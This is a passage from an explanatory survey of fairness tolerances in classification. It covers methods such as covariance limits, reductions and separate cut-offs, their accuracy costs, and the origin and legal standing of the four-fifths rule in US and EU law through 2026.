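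With two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between their average distances, not the difference between their selection rates. Suppose the distances in one group are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and in the other −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier selects three quarters of the first group and one quarter of the second. A bound on covariance therefore does not limit the difference in selection rates. On the two data sets that Zafar and colleagues tried, a US census file and a bank's marketing records, the ratio of selection rates did move closer to 1 as they tightened $c$. A developer with a tolerance in percentage points still has to find the right $c$ by trial.

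Zafar and colleagues also solve the reverse problem, for businesses that cannot accept a classifier below a certain accuracy. They set a maximum loss of accuracy and minimise the covariance within that limit, so the size of the gap is not fixed in advance.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, limit the selection rates themselves. Their method works with any training algorithm that can weight some errors more heavily than others. It adds a penalty for breaking each limit to the error that the algorithm minimizes. After each round of training, it measures the selection rates, raises the penalties for the limits that the classifier broke, lowers the others and trains again.

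In a simplified version with a single penalty, suppose each percentage point of gap between men's and women's selection rates counts as much as 0.1 percentage points of error in the 2009 census sample. Selecting a man widens the gap, which adds the equivalent of 0.15 of an error. Selecting a woman narrows it, which offsets 0.30 of an error, twice as much because the sample has half as many women as men. The best rule is then to select a man only if his chance of a high income is above 57.5%, and a woman only if hers is above 35%. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 50% for both. A classifier without access to sex can only approximate these thresholds, using features related to sex.

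The method returns a collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision, which lets it meet a tolerance exactly. For example, if one classifier has a gap of 2 points and another a gap of 9, using the second with probability 3/7 and the first otherwise gives an expected gap of 5 points. The resulting mixture has the lowest training error of any such mixture within the limits, up to a small margin that the user sets. However, two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and a bank may find this hard to explain to the one it refused.

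The tolerance also has a slightly different meaning in this method, because Agarwal and colleagues limit the distance between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, points out that two groups can therefore differ by up to twice the bound. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is halfway between their rates, so a bound of 5 points allows a gap of 10. In the census sample, where a third of the people are women, the same bound allows a gap of 7.5 points.

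### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer can also leave training unchanged and apply a lower cut-off to the disadvantaged group. This works with any classifier that produces scores, including one bought from a vendor. In a version that Kamishima and colleagues describe, the two cut-offs move by equal amounts in opposite directions. For example, the classifier might accept members of the favoured group who score at least 0.6 and members of the other group who score at least 0.4. The method changes decisions only for people who score between the two cut-offs, where predictions are least certain.

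The objection to separate cut-offs is that a man and a woman who both score 0.5 get different decisions because of their sex. Kamiran and Calders rule this out for their own methods. Zafar and colleagues add that separate cut-offs may replace one kind of discrimination in law with another. Unequal outcomes count as disparate impact, but separate cut-offs base decisions partly on a person's sex or race, which is disparate treatment.

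Unlike separate cut-offs for each group, methods that use the sensitive attribute only in training treat people with identical features identically. But they still weight those features to raise one group's selection rate, and they do it less precisely. If the aim is to select more women, a man with features typical of women benefits, while a woman without them gains nothing. Kamiran and Calders therefore treat separate cut-offs as the theoretical best case, which a classifier with less information cannot beat.

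### Why the achieved gap differs from the target

In the Eindhoven group's 2009 experiments, removing the whole gap from the training data only reduced the gap in the predictions from 16.76 to 4.98 points. In later experiments by Kamiran and Calders, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points for a decision tree, and from 17.93 to 0.11 points for a classifier that compares each person with the seven most similar people in the training data. When Zafar and colleagues applied preferential sampling to logistic regression and another linear classifier, the ratio of selection rates never reached 0.8.

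One reason is that a repair balances the labels between men and women overall, but not among people with similar features. The few hundred people whose labels change are far outnumbered by similar people whose labels don't, so the new classifier may average out the changes and continue to rely on features such as marital status. The extent depends on the training algorithm. Kamiran and Calders found that massaging reduced both the gap and the accuracy more for algorithms that react strongly to small changes in the data, such as decision trees, than for more stable ones such as naive Bayes.

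Another reason is that the classifier has to turn probabilities into decisions. Suppose a model gives every woman a 45% chance of a favourable label, half the men a 90% chance and the other half no chance. The average is 45% for both sexes, so the probabilities look balanced. With a cut-off of 50%, however, the classifier selects half the men and no women. Kamishima and colleagues tested how much this matters by adjusting naive Bayes classifiers to balance either the modelled probabilities or the actual decisions.

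| Data | Ordinary naive Bayes, without sex | Probabilities balanced | Decisions balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 34.8 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| Dutch census | 15.9 | 34.6 | −0.2 |

The figures are gaps in points. In the Dutch data, the classifier with balanced probabilities had a larger gap than the ordinary one, though some of the increase may be because the adjusted classifiers use sex and the ordinary one does not. A developer who wants to limit the gap in decisions should therefore measure that gap directly.

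Even then, the gap can be different among new people. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, shows how much it can grow when developers choose cut-offs on the same records they used for training. One of its models, a random forest, combines many decision trees and fits its training records almost perfectly. Its scores are far more certain for the people in those records than for anyone else, so cut-offs that equalise the selection rates in training do not equalise them for new people. In data on pupils' maths results, separate cut-offs for boys and girls increased the gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When the author set aside a quarter of the training records and chose the cut-offs on those, the gap fell to 0.7 points. With logistic regression and another tree-based method, however, the gap fell by less when he used set-aside records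 than when he did not.

Even when predictions are adjusted on one sample and tested on another, some difference between groups remains because no two samples are alike. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* tests this with income predictions for White, Black and Asian adults in California. With a tolerance of zero, the three groups' distributions matched almost to the limits of computer arithmetic in the sample used for fitting. In the test sample, the adjustment reduced the largest distance between any two groups by 71%. A developer who must keep the difference within 5 points would therefore be wise to set a lower tolerance when fitting.

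### The least that a smaller gap can cost

Kamiran and Calders worked out how much accuracy a developer must give up to narrow the gap. They begin with a perfect classifier, whose predictions match every recorded label. Changing any prediction introduces an error, so the most accurate way to narrow the gap is to change as few predictions as possible.

Accepting one more woman in the 2009 census sample raises the women's selection rate by 1/5,421. Rejecting one more man lowers the men's rate by 1/10,860, about half as much. Each change adds one error. The table shows three ways to remove the whole 19.13-point gap.

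| Method | Predictions changed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept more women | 1,037 | 6.4 points |
| Reject more men | 2,078 | 12.8 points |
| Equal numbers of both | 692 of each | 8.5 points |

The minimum is therefore 6.4 points. If the number of favourable labels has to stay the same, the classifier must reject a man for every additional woman it accepts, and the minimum is 8.5 points. In general, the smallest possible losses are

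$$\text{accuracy lost} = \frac{\min(n_1, n_2)}{n}\times\text{reduction in gap}$$

and, with the number of favourable labels fixed,

$$\text{accuracy lost} = \frac{2\,n_1 n_2}{n^2}\times\text{reduction in gap}$$

where $n = n_1 + n_2$. Both are linear, so every point of the gap costs the same. A tolerance of 5 points in the census sample saves about a quarter of the cost and brings the minimum down to 4.7 points, or 6.3 with the number fixed.

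The formula also shows that accuracy falls least when the errors are made in the smaller group, whether or not that group is the disadvantaged one. In the bank data that Zafar and colleagues used, 34% of the 1,978 clients who were under 25 or over 60 had opened a savings deposit, compared with 10% of the 39,210 clients in between. An otherwise perfect classifier could close this gap by wrongly rejecting 470 of the 670 young and old clients who had opened one. That would lower accuracy by only 1.1 points overall, but by 24 points within the smaller group. Closing the gap by changing decisions in the larger group instead would mean wrongly accepting about 9,300 clients. The classifiers in the experiment narrowed the gap by rejecting young and old clients, and Zafar and colleagues remark that a bank might prefer finding new customers to losing existing ones.

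They therefore tried a version that stops the classifier from rejecting anyone in the favoured group whom it would otherwise have accepted. This version closed the gap by accepting more people from both groups, and was less accurate at the same ratio. A small loss of overall accuracy can thus hide a large loss for a few people. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* reports a similar pattern in a simulation with three groups. At a tolerance of half the original gap, predictions for the smallest group moved almost three times as far as those for the largest.

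### Why the first reductions are cheaper with scores

Reducing the gap loses less accuracy with a real classifier than with a perfect one, because some of the predictions it reverses were already wrong. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time and the developer reverses some of its predictions at random. Of every 100 reversals, on average 85 turn a correct prediction into an error and 15 correct an error, a net loss of 70 correct predictions. Kamiran and Calders prove that the accuracy lost for each point of the gap is multiplied by this factor of 0.70, which is twice the classifier's accuracy minus one, so the trade-off is still linear.

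A developer who has scores can do better than reversing predictions at random. A woman with a 45% chance of a high income is just below the usual cut-off of 50%. Accepting her instead of rejecting her raises the probability of a mistake from 45% to 55%, so the change adds only 0.1 errors on average. The next table shows how the added errors increase as the cut-off for women falls. It uses the group sizes of the census sample and assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities.

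| Chance of a high income for the next woman accepted | Expected extra errors | Accuracy lost per point of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.03 points |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.17 points |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.30 points |

The accuracy lost per point of discrimination removed starts near zero and approaches 0.33 points, the rate for a perfect classifier, which is certain about everyone. Kamiran and Calders did not work out this case in full, but they tested three kinds of classifier on census data and found that choosing whom to change by score gave considerably better results than choosing at random.

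Their preferential sampling also uses scores to decide which records to duplicate or drop. It lowered the decision tree's gap by 13.2 points and its accuracy by about 1.8 points, from 86.05% to 84.3%. By the formula above, reversing the tree's predictions at random to get the same reduction would have lowered accuracy by at least 3.1 points. Kamishima and colleagues used separate cut-offs to remove a gap of 17.2 points from a logistic regression on US census data. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points, or by 2.9 when they also kept the share of favourable labels unchanged. In the Dutch data, removing a gap of almost the same size lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

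A 2-point loss of accuracy is less trivial than it sounds. On the census file used by Kamiran and Calders, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has no gap between groups and is right 76.3% of the time. The decision tree is less than 10 points more accurate, so a 2-point loss removes about a fifth of its advantage over that classifier.

### Errors against biased labels

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded labels, so a prediction that contradicts its label counts as an error. If the labels result from discrimination, some of the predictions counted as errors correct it.

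Nobody can measure this effect on real data, which lack the labels a fair employer would have assigned. Kamishima and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 people with 20 yes-or-no features. Eighteen of the features determined a fair label and the other two determined the sensitive attribute, apart from a little random noise. A biased label depended on all 20. They trained the classifiers only on the biased labels, then compared the predictions with both the fair and the biased labels, averaging the results over 100 such data sets.

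| Classifier | Correct by biased labels | Correct by fair labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.4% | 89.4% | 18.9 points |
| Logistic regression with separate cut-offs | 93.3% | 92.2% | 1.2 points |

Removing the gap lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on the usual measure but raised it by 2.8 points when measured against the fair labels. The other methods that Kamishima and colleagues tested produced the same pattern.

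The experiment shows that a measured loss of accuracy can be a real gain, but not how often this happens. Kamishima and colleagues built their data so that the fair labels were independent of the sensitive attribute, so independence was correct by design. If the groups really differ in what the label records, forcing the gap to zero produces real mistakes. In Kamiran and Calders's mortgage example, the labels are correct and the lost accuracy means more bad loans. The accuracy lost against recorded labels is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the real loss when there is reason to think that the labels disadvantage the group with the lower selection rate.

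### Results from 2026

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, an October 2026 study, extends the trade-off to numerical predictions such as incomes. For two groups and squared error, it derives the best adjustment exactly. Suppose the predictions for the two groups differ by $D$ at every rank, from the lowest to the highest, and the groups make up shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the population. To reduce the difference to ε, the best method moves the predictions for the first group by $r_2(D - \varepsilon)$ and those for the second by $r_1(D - \varepsilon)$ towards each other. The average squared error then rises by

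$$r_1 r_2^2 (D-\varepsilon)^2 + r_2 r_1^2 (D-\varepsilon)^2 = r_1 r_2\,(D-\varepsilon)^2$$

The added error grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so closing half the gap adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it. Under the older linear rule for classifiers, it would add half as much. The study's simulations agree with the squared formula, since a tolerance of half the original gap added about a quarter as much error as exact parity did.

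The study then predicted the incomes, on a logarithmic scale, of White and non-White adults from 207,019 California census survey records. Exact parity lowered $R^2$, the share of the variation in incomes that the predictions explain, only slightly, from 0.582 to 0.574. A tolerance of about half the original gap recovered about 61% of that loss, compared with the 73% or so that the formula suggests. Part of the shortfall arises because the adjustment replaces each person's prediction according to an estimated rank, which slightly reduces accuracy even apart from any fairness requirement. The adjustment uses each person's group, so it is open to the same objection as separate cut-offs.

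*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports less consistent results. The study applied separate cut-offs, with a target gap of zero, to up to three kinds of model in each of eight evaluations, two of which used the same law school data, for a total of 21 combinations of model and data. The method narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations where it was originally above 20 points, and widened it in three of the four where it was originally below 5 points. The table gives some of the gaps, in points.

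| Data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Logistic regression | 32.9 | 1.1 |
| Pupils' maths results | Logistic regression | 21.2 | 1.0 |
| Health survey | Gradient boosting | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Consumer loans | Gradient boosting | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm loans | Gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Criminal defendants | Logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 |

Most of the failures at large gaps came from how the gap was measured. The study measured the largest gap between any two groups, and the test data on criminal defendants included only seven Asian people and one Native American. Among groups of at least 30 people, the gap fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points. With this minimum size, the method narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was the random forest on pupils' results, which improved once its cut-offs came from separate records.

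The increases at small gaps were slight, and none of the four gaps exceeded 3.1 points afterwards. Still, a positive tolerance has an advantage over a target of zero here, because a developer with a tolerance of 5 points would have left all four classifiers alone. A target of zero also often left a substantial gap, which was still above 10 points in nine of the 21 combinations.

On the law school data, in the evaluation that reported accuracy, the method removed 96% to 97% of the gap for all three models, but the loss of accuracy varied widely. Logistic regression lost 14.8 points, gradient boosting 15.9 and the random forest only 1.0. These figures are hard to compare with the older ones because the study both limited the gap and changed how the cut-offs were chosen. The original classifiers used the standard cut-off, while the new cut-offs maximise balanced accuracy, which gives the groups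 with favourable and unfavourable labels equal weight whatever their sizes. Some of the loss would therefore have occurred without any limit on the gap.

On the consumer loans, where the models predict default, gradient boosting originally flagged the quarter of borrowers with the lowest incomes 2.8 times as often as the quarter with the highest. Changing the cut-offs made the two rates almost equal, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate of 20%. Kamiran and Calders's condition that the number of favourable labels should stay about the same would have ruled this out.

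## Where do customary limits such as four-fifths come from?

The most widely used tolerance, a minimum selection-rate ratio of 0.8 (the four-fifths rule), began as a compromise on a Californian committee in the early 1970s. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 to help decide which employers to investigate. Computer scientists later made it a definition of disparate impact and a default setting in software. The other common figure, a maximum difference of 0.1, does not come from the law. In late 2026 the US government was close to withdrawing the guideline that contains the four-fifths rule, but the statute behind the guideline was still in force.

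### A compromise between 70% and 90%

In 1971, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 specialists to write rules for job tests. The Commission published the rules in October 1972, in the first official document to contain the 80% test. According to the consultant Dan Biddle's account in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, the test came out of two compromises. Panel members wanted a test of statistical significance, but the state's enforcement staff could not have carried one out. Some members also wanted a minimum ratio of 70% while others wanted 90%, so the panel chose 80%. Nobody derived the figure from a study of how large a gap has to be before it indicates discrimination.

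The federal agencies came to the four-fifths rule through a dispute about written tests. Many employers used tests that rejected a higher share of minority applicants, often without evidence that the tests predicted success on the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, issued its first guidance on testing in 1966. By the end of 1976 it was using one set of guidelines, while the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission were using another. The four agencies published a joint draft in December 1977, received comments from more than 200 organisations and individuals, and issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978) the following August.

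Under the Guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact". A higher rate generally will not be. The agencies describe this as a rule of thumb meant to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, and state that it is not a legal definition of discrimination.

### The exceptions

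The word "generally" allows for exceptions in both directions. An employer who hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1. Such a gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The agencies may then look at a longer period, or at results from employers who used the same procedure in similar circumstances.

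A gap within the four-fifths limit can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Suppose an employer tests 20,000 men and 20,000 women and passes 50% of the men and 42% of the women. The ratio is 0.84, above the limit of 0.8, but 1,600 more women would have passed at the men's rate, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Other exceptions concern who applies. An employer who recruits hard among a minority may attract an unusual pool of candidates from that group, which can push the ratio below 0.8 without any discrimination. An employer with a reputation for rejecting women may receive few applications from them, and the agencies note that applying the rule mechanically would then let that employer escape scrutiny because of its own discrimination. If an employer keeps no figures and a group is underrepresented in a job compared with the relevant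 labour force, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

During the consultation, some employers and professionals had wanted a significance test instead of the four-fifths rule, and some civil rights groups had objected that the rule permitted unlawful discrimination. The EEOC and the other agencies replied that most employers fill too few posts of any one kind to rely mainly on significance tests, and that courts had found adverse impact without them.

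The Guidelines are also narrower than many of their later users assume. They apply to employment decisions and to differences by race, sex and ethnic group, and they expressly exclude the laws on age and disability. When Zafar and colleagues used the 80% standard to assess how their classifier treated young and old bank clients, they applied it to a decision and a characteristic it had never covered.

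### Passing overall is not a defence

An employer can fail the four-fifths rule at one stage of selection and still pass it overall. Under the Guidelines, the agencies first examine the whole process, which employers called the "bottom line". If the final selection rates show no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine the separate tests and interviews. They presented this as a choice about how to use their resources and left the legal question to the courts.

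In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled on a promotion process in which a state agency required candidates to pass a written test, then chose among those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 0.59, in favour of Black candidates |

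The state argued that the overall result favoured Black candidates. The Court ruled that candidates who failed the test could still sue, because the law protects individuals, and promoting one person doesn't make up for wrongly excluding another. A company whose classifier screens applicants before human interviews therefore cannot defend the classifier by pointing to its final hiring figures.

### What happens after the gap

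Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, contains no numerical limit. The Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs*, a 1971 case about a power company's diploma requirement, and Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of much of the doctrine, describes how a disparate-impact case now proceeds.

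1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step, where even a ratio is not always enough. In *Wards Cove* (1989), most unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, while most workers in its better jobs were white. The Supreme Court ruled that this comparison was not proof because it did not identify a hiring practice that had caused the difference.

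At the second step, an employer normally has to validate the test by showing that it measures or predicts job performance. The employer can show that test scores correlate with later performance, or that the test is a sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. The Guidelines require stronger evidence for ranking applicants by score than for rejecting those who are clearly unqualified, because ranking usually produces a larger gap. An employer whose cut-off has an adverse impact must also justify the cut-off.

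In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a ratio well below four-fifths did not by itself give an employer strong reason to expect to lose a disparate impact suit. In New Haven, 16 of 25 white firefighters passed an examination for promotion to captain, compared with three of eight Black and three of eight Hispanic firefighters, a pass-rate ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and a group of firefighters who had expected promotion sued. The Court found that the examination was job-related and that nobody had shown that an equally valid alternative was available. It ruled that the city had broken the law by discarding the results because of the candidates' race.

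### How 0.8 became a definition

The Pisa researchers let the analyst choose α, their limit on how much a sensitive condition may raise a rule's confidence. Later work in data mining took a value for α from US law. For example, in *Discrimination- and privacy-aware patterns*, Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues translate the four-fifths rule into α = 1.25 (1/0.8).

The four-fifths rule translates to a limit of 1.25 only if one divides the higher selection rate by the lower. Many rules in this literature concern refusals, such as a "bad credit" label, and a limit of 1.25 on refusal rates is a different test. An employer who hires 20% of men and 10% of women has a selection ratio of 0.5 and fails the four-fifths rule. But the same employer rejects 90% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of 1.125, which is within the 1.25 limit.

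The definition that became standard in machine learning comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula, then adopt one based on the EEOC's rule. A data set has disparate impact if

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} \le 0.8$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the selection rates of the favoured group and the other group. The Guidelines' exceptions are gone, and so are the second and third steps of a legal case. (The border has moved slightly as well. A ratio of exactly 0.8 has disparate impact under this definition, whereas the Guidelines require it to be below 0.8.)

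With a fixed number, Feldman and colleagues could prove something that the legal rule does not offer. They wanted to certify that a set of features is safe before anyone trains a classifier on it. Suppose someone tries to guess people's group from the decisions alone, by guessing "favoured" for everyone selected and "other" for everyone rejected. This guess is wrong for a share $p_2$ of the disadvantaged group and a share $1 - p_1$ of the favoured group. The average of the two is the balanced error rate:

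$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{p_2 + (1 - p_1)}{2}$$

If the ratio is 0.8 or lower, $p_1$ is at least $1.25\,p_2$, so

$$\text{balanced error} \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{p_2}{8}$$

Disparate impact therefore makes it possible to guess the group with a balanced error below 50%, the error of a coin toss. This means a classifier can be certified as free of disparate impact if the features it uses don't allow the group to be guessed accurately enough. For a classifier that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group, the bound on the error is 45%. If no method can guess the group from the features with a balanced error of 45% or less, no such classifier using only those features can have a ratio of 0.8 or lower.

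The certificate is harder to obtain when few people are selected. At a selection rate of 4%, the bound is 49.5%, so the features must be almost useless for guessing the group. An auditor also cannot try every possible way of guessing, so in practice the auditor trains one or more classifiers to guess the group. Their failure is good evidence, but not proof.

### Defaults in software

Several free software packages for measuring fairness have built-in limits for what counts as fair. The online demonstration of IBM's AI Fairness 360 treats a ratio of selection rates as fair if it is between 0.8 and 1.25, and a difference in selection rates as fair if it is between −0.1 and 0.1. Aequitas, developed by a group at the University of Chicago, and dalex, a package for examining and explaining models, both use the range from 0.8 to 1.25 by default.

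The upper limit of 1.25 does not appear in the Guidelines, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. A program that divides the supposedly disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's can get a ratio above 1, and a limit of 1.25 (1/0.8) then applies the same test in the other direction. Some papers use 1.2 instead, which is slightly stricter in that direction because 1/1.2 is about 0.83.

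Aequitas and dalex also apply the range to ratios of error rates. The four-fifths rule does not support this use, because the Guidelines compare the rates at which employers select people and do not cover false positives. Suppose a bank's classifier wrongly flags 1% of reliable borrowers in one group and 1.3% in another. The ratio is 0.77, which counts as a failure, although the difference is three in every thousand reliable borrowers.

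Fairlearn, a library that began at Microsoft, reports the ratio and the difference without a pass mark, and its user guide warns that people often misapply the four-fifths rule. But a training algorithm needs a numerical limit, and Fairlearn's version of the method by Agarwal and colleagues allows, by default, a difference of 0.01, or one percentage point, between a group's selection rate and the overall rate.

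| Number | Where it is used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | Uniform Guidelines, Feldman and colleagues, software | Compromise in California, then a federal guideline |
| Ratio of at most 1.25 | α in data mining, software | Arithmetic, 1/0.8 |
| Difference of at most 0.1 | AI Fairness 360, research papers | Convention |
| Distance of at most 0.01 from the overall rate | Fairlearn's training method | Software setting |

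The limit of 0.1 on the difference in selection rates may have seemed natural because it matches the four-fifths rule when the higher rate is 50%, though not at other rates. Developers who cite "the legal standard" for it are mistaken. If they keep it because it is the suggested value in their software, they are letting a programmer choose the tolerance for them.

### Is the rule the same as disparate impact?

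Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists took one part of a body of law and gave it the name of the whole. This also changed what the number is for. The agencies used it to decide where to look for discrimination, but a metric called "disparate impact" with a range marked "fair" implies to developers that any result in that range is permitted. Software packages then spread this reading to people who have never seen the Guidelines.

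In the case law, meeting or failing the four-fifths rule does not settle liability. In *Teal*, the final promotion rates satisfied the rule, but the employer could still be sued. In *Ricci*, the ratio was 0.59, but the Court saw no sufficient reason to expect liability. A developer's system could therefore be unlawful with a ratio of 0.85 or lawful with a ratio of 0.75.

The rule is still defensible as a screen. It needs only four counts, so a small employer can calculate it without a statistician and a rejected applicant can check it. It also flags large relative gaps, where an investigation is more likely to find something. The exact figure matters less in a screen, because a false alarm leads only to a closer look and the exceptions let an investigator pursue a gap that the rule misses.

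The origin of the four-fifths rule does not justify 0.8 as a target for training. An algorithm that lowers a cut-off until the ratio reaches 0.8 will stop there, and no one goes on to examine job performance and alternatives, which is the next step under the law. Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim have also criticised this use of the rule.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The EEOC adopted a new enforcement plan on 4 June 2026, according to Amundsen Davis (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate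 Impact* reports that the agency decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases.

Five days after the plan, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, mainly because of the incentives they create for employers. Nearly every job requirement has some disparate impact on some group, and an employer who wants to keep such a requirement has to produce a validation study that meets between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements. Adjusting hiring until the gap disappears is cheaper, so the Office argued that the government was pressing employers to discriminate by race. It concluded that courts should treat disparate impact only as a way of uncovering probable intentional discrimination.

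The incentive is real, since the Guidelines let an employer either validate a procedure or eliminate its adverse impact. In 1978 psychologists already worried that the second option would encourage the use of tests that measure nothing. But the remedy in the opinion goes well beyond simplifying the paperwork. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements would be presumed to be job-related. The Supreme Court struck down just such a graduation requirement in *Griggs*. The opinion tries to reconcile its presumption with *Griggs* by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination at the power company, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Court, however, decided the case on the premise that the company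 had not intended to discriminate.

Other federal bodies followed. On 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. It kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. In October the EEOC revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

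### Where the four-fifths rule stood in December 2026

Also in October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind what Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* calls "decades-old guidelines" on hiring, almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines. The agency's published agenda, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins analysed in July, scheduled their rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the four-fifths rule was still formally in place, but the EEOC, the agency best known for it, had stopped investigating the cases the rule was meant to identify.

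The rescission would remove only the EEOC's version of the Guidelines and, according to the agenda, would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them. The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) shows that the Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code in mid-June.

Two further proposals concern data. One would end the duty to keep records that allow an analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The other, which the EEOC (2026) published in July, would abolish the reports in which larger employers state the make-up of their workforce. The first matters more for measuring dependence, because an employer without applicant records cannot calculate the ratio of selection rates. Nobody can calculate a selection rate from the workforce reports, since they count employees and not applicants.

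Title VII has not changed. The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring note, and employers can still face claims from the people they reject. Ogletree Deakins consider it an open question whether courts will still treat the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive after a rescission. They advise employers to keep their records, because a challenged employer would still have to prove business necessity under the statute, and the Guidelines supplied the accepted way of doing so. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test under the statute is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that this applies equally to written tests and AI programs that score CVs.

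State law also continues to apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if its effect is to discriminate against a protected group, but the law sets no numerical limit. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report selection-rate ratios, but sets no minimum ratio. California's employment regulations adopted the federal Guidelines by reference, and since October 2025 the state's rules have expressly covered automated decision systems. The four-fifths rule, which began in California, may therefore outlast its federal version there.

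### Why European courts have no single number

In European Union law, the corresponding concept is indirect discrimination. The 2000 directive on racial equality defines it as an apparently neutral rule or practice that, without sufficient justification, would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The words "would put" mean that a claimant need not wait until enough people have been disadvantaged to count them. Under the directive, national law determines whether claimants may use statistics. A compulsory ratio would also be unworkable in the many member states that collect little or no data on ethnicity.

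Where statistics are available, the Court of Justice has declined to fix a limit. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two British women challenged a rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The ratio is 0.89 and the difference 8.5 points, so the rule would have passed both of the customary tests. (Counted by the people it excluded, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, the ratio is 0.73 and it would have failed the four-fifths test.)

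The Court thought these figures did not, on the face of it, show a considerably smaller percentage of women. But it added that a smaller gap could also be evidence if it stayed relatively constant over a long period, and it left the assessment to the British courts. In 2000, a majority of the House of Lords, then the highest British court, found that the gap had lasted long enough to require justification, and the judges accepted the one the government gave.

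A single limit applied to one year's figures could not have taken that persistence into account. The Court of Justice also held, in *CHEZ* (2015), that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or especially obvious. In that case, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at a normal height elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to examine their data for possible biases, but it too sets no figure for how large a gap between groups they may leave.

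## How can one tell from data whether a tolerance is exceeded?

The gap between two groups in a sample differs by chance from the gap the same decision-maker would produce in the long run, so an auditor has to estimate how far off the measured gap could be before comparing it with a tolerance. If both groups have 100 people, a measured gap of 10 percentage points is compatible with no long-run gap and with one of more than 20 points.

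### Any gap, too large a gap, or an acceptable gap

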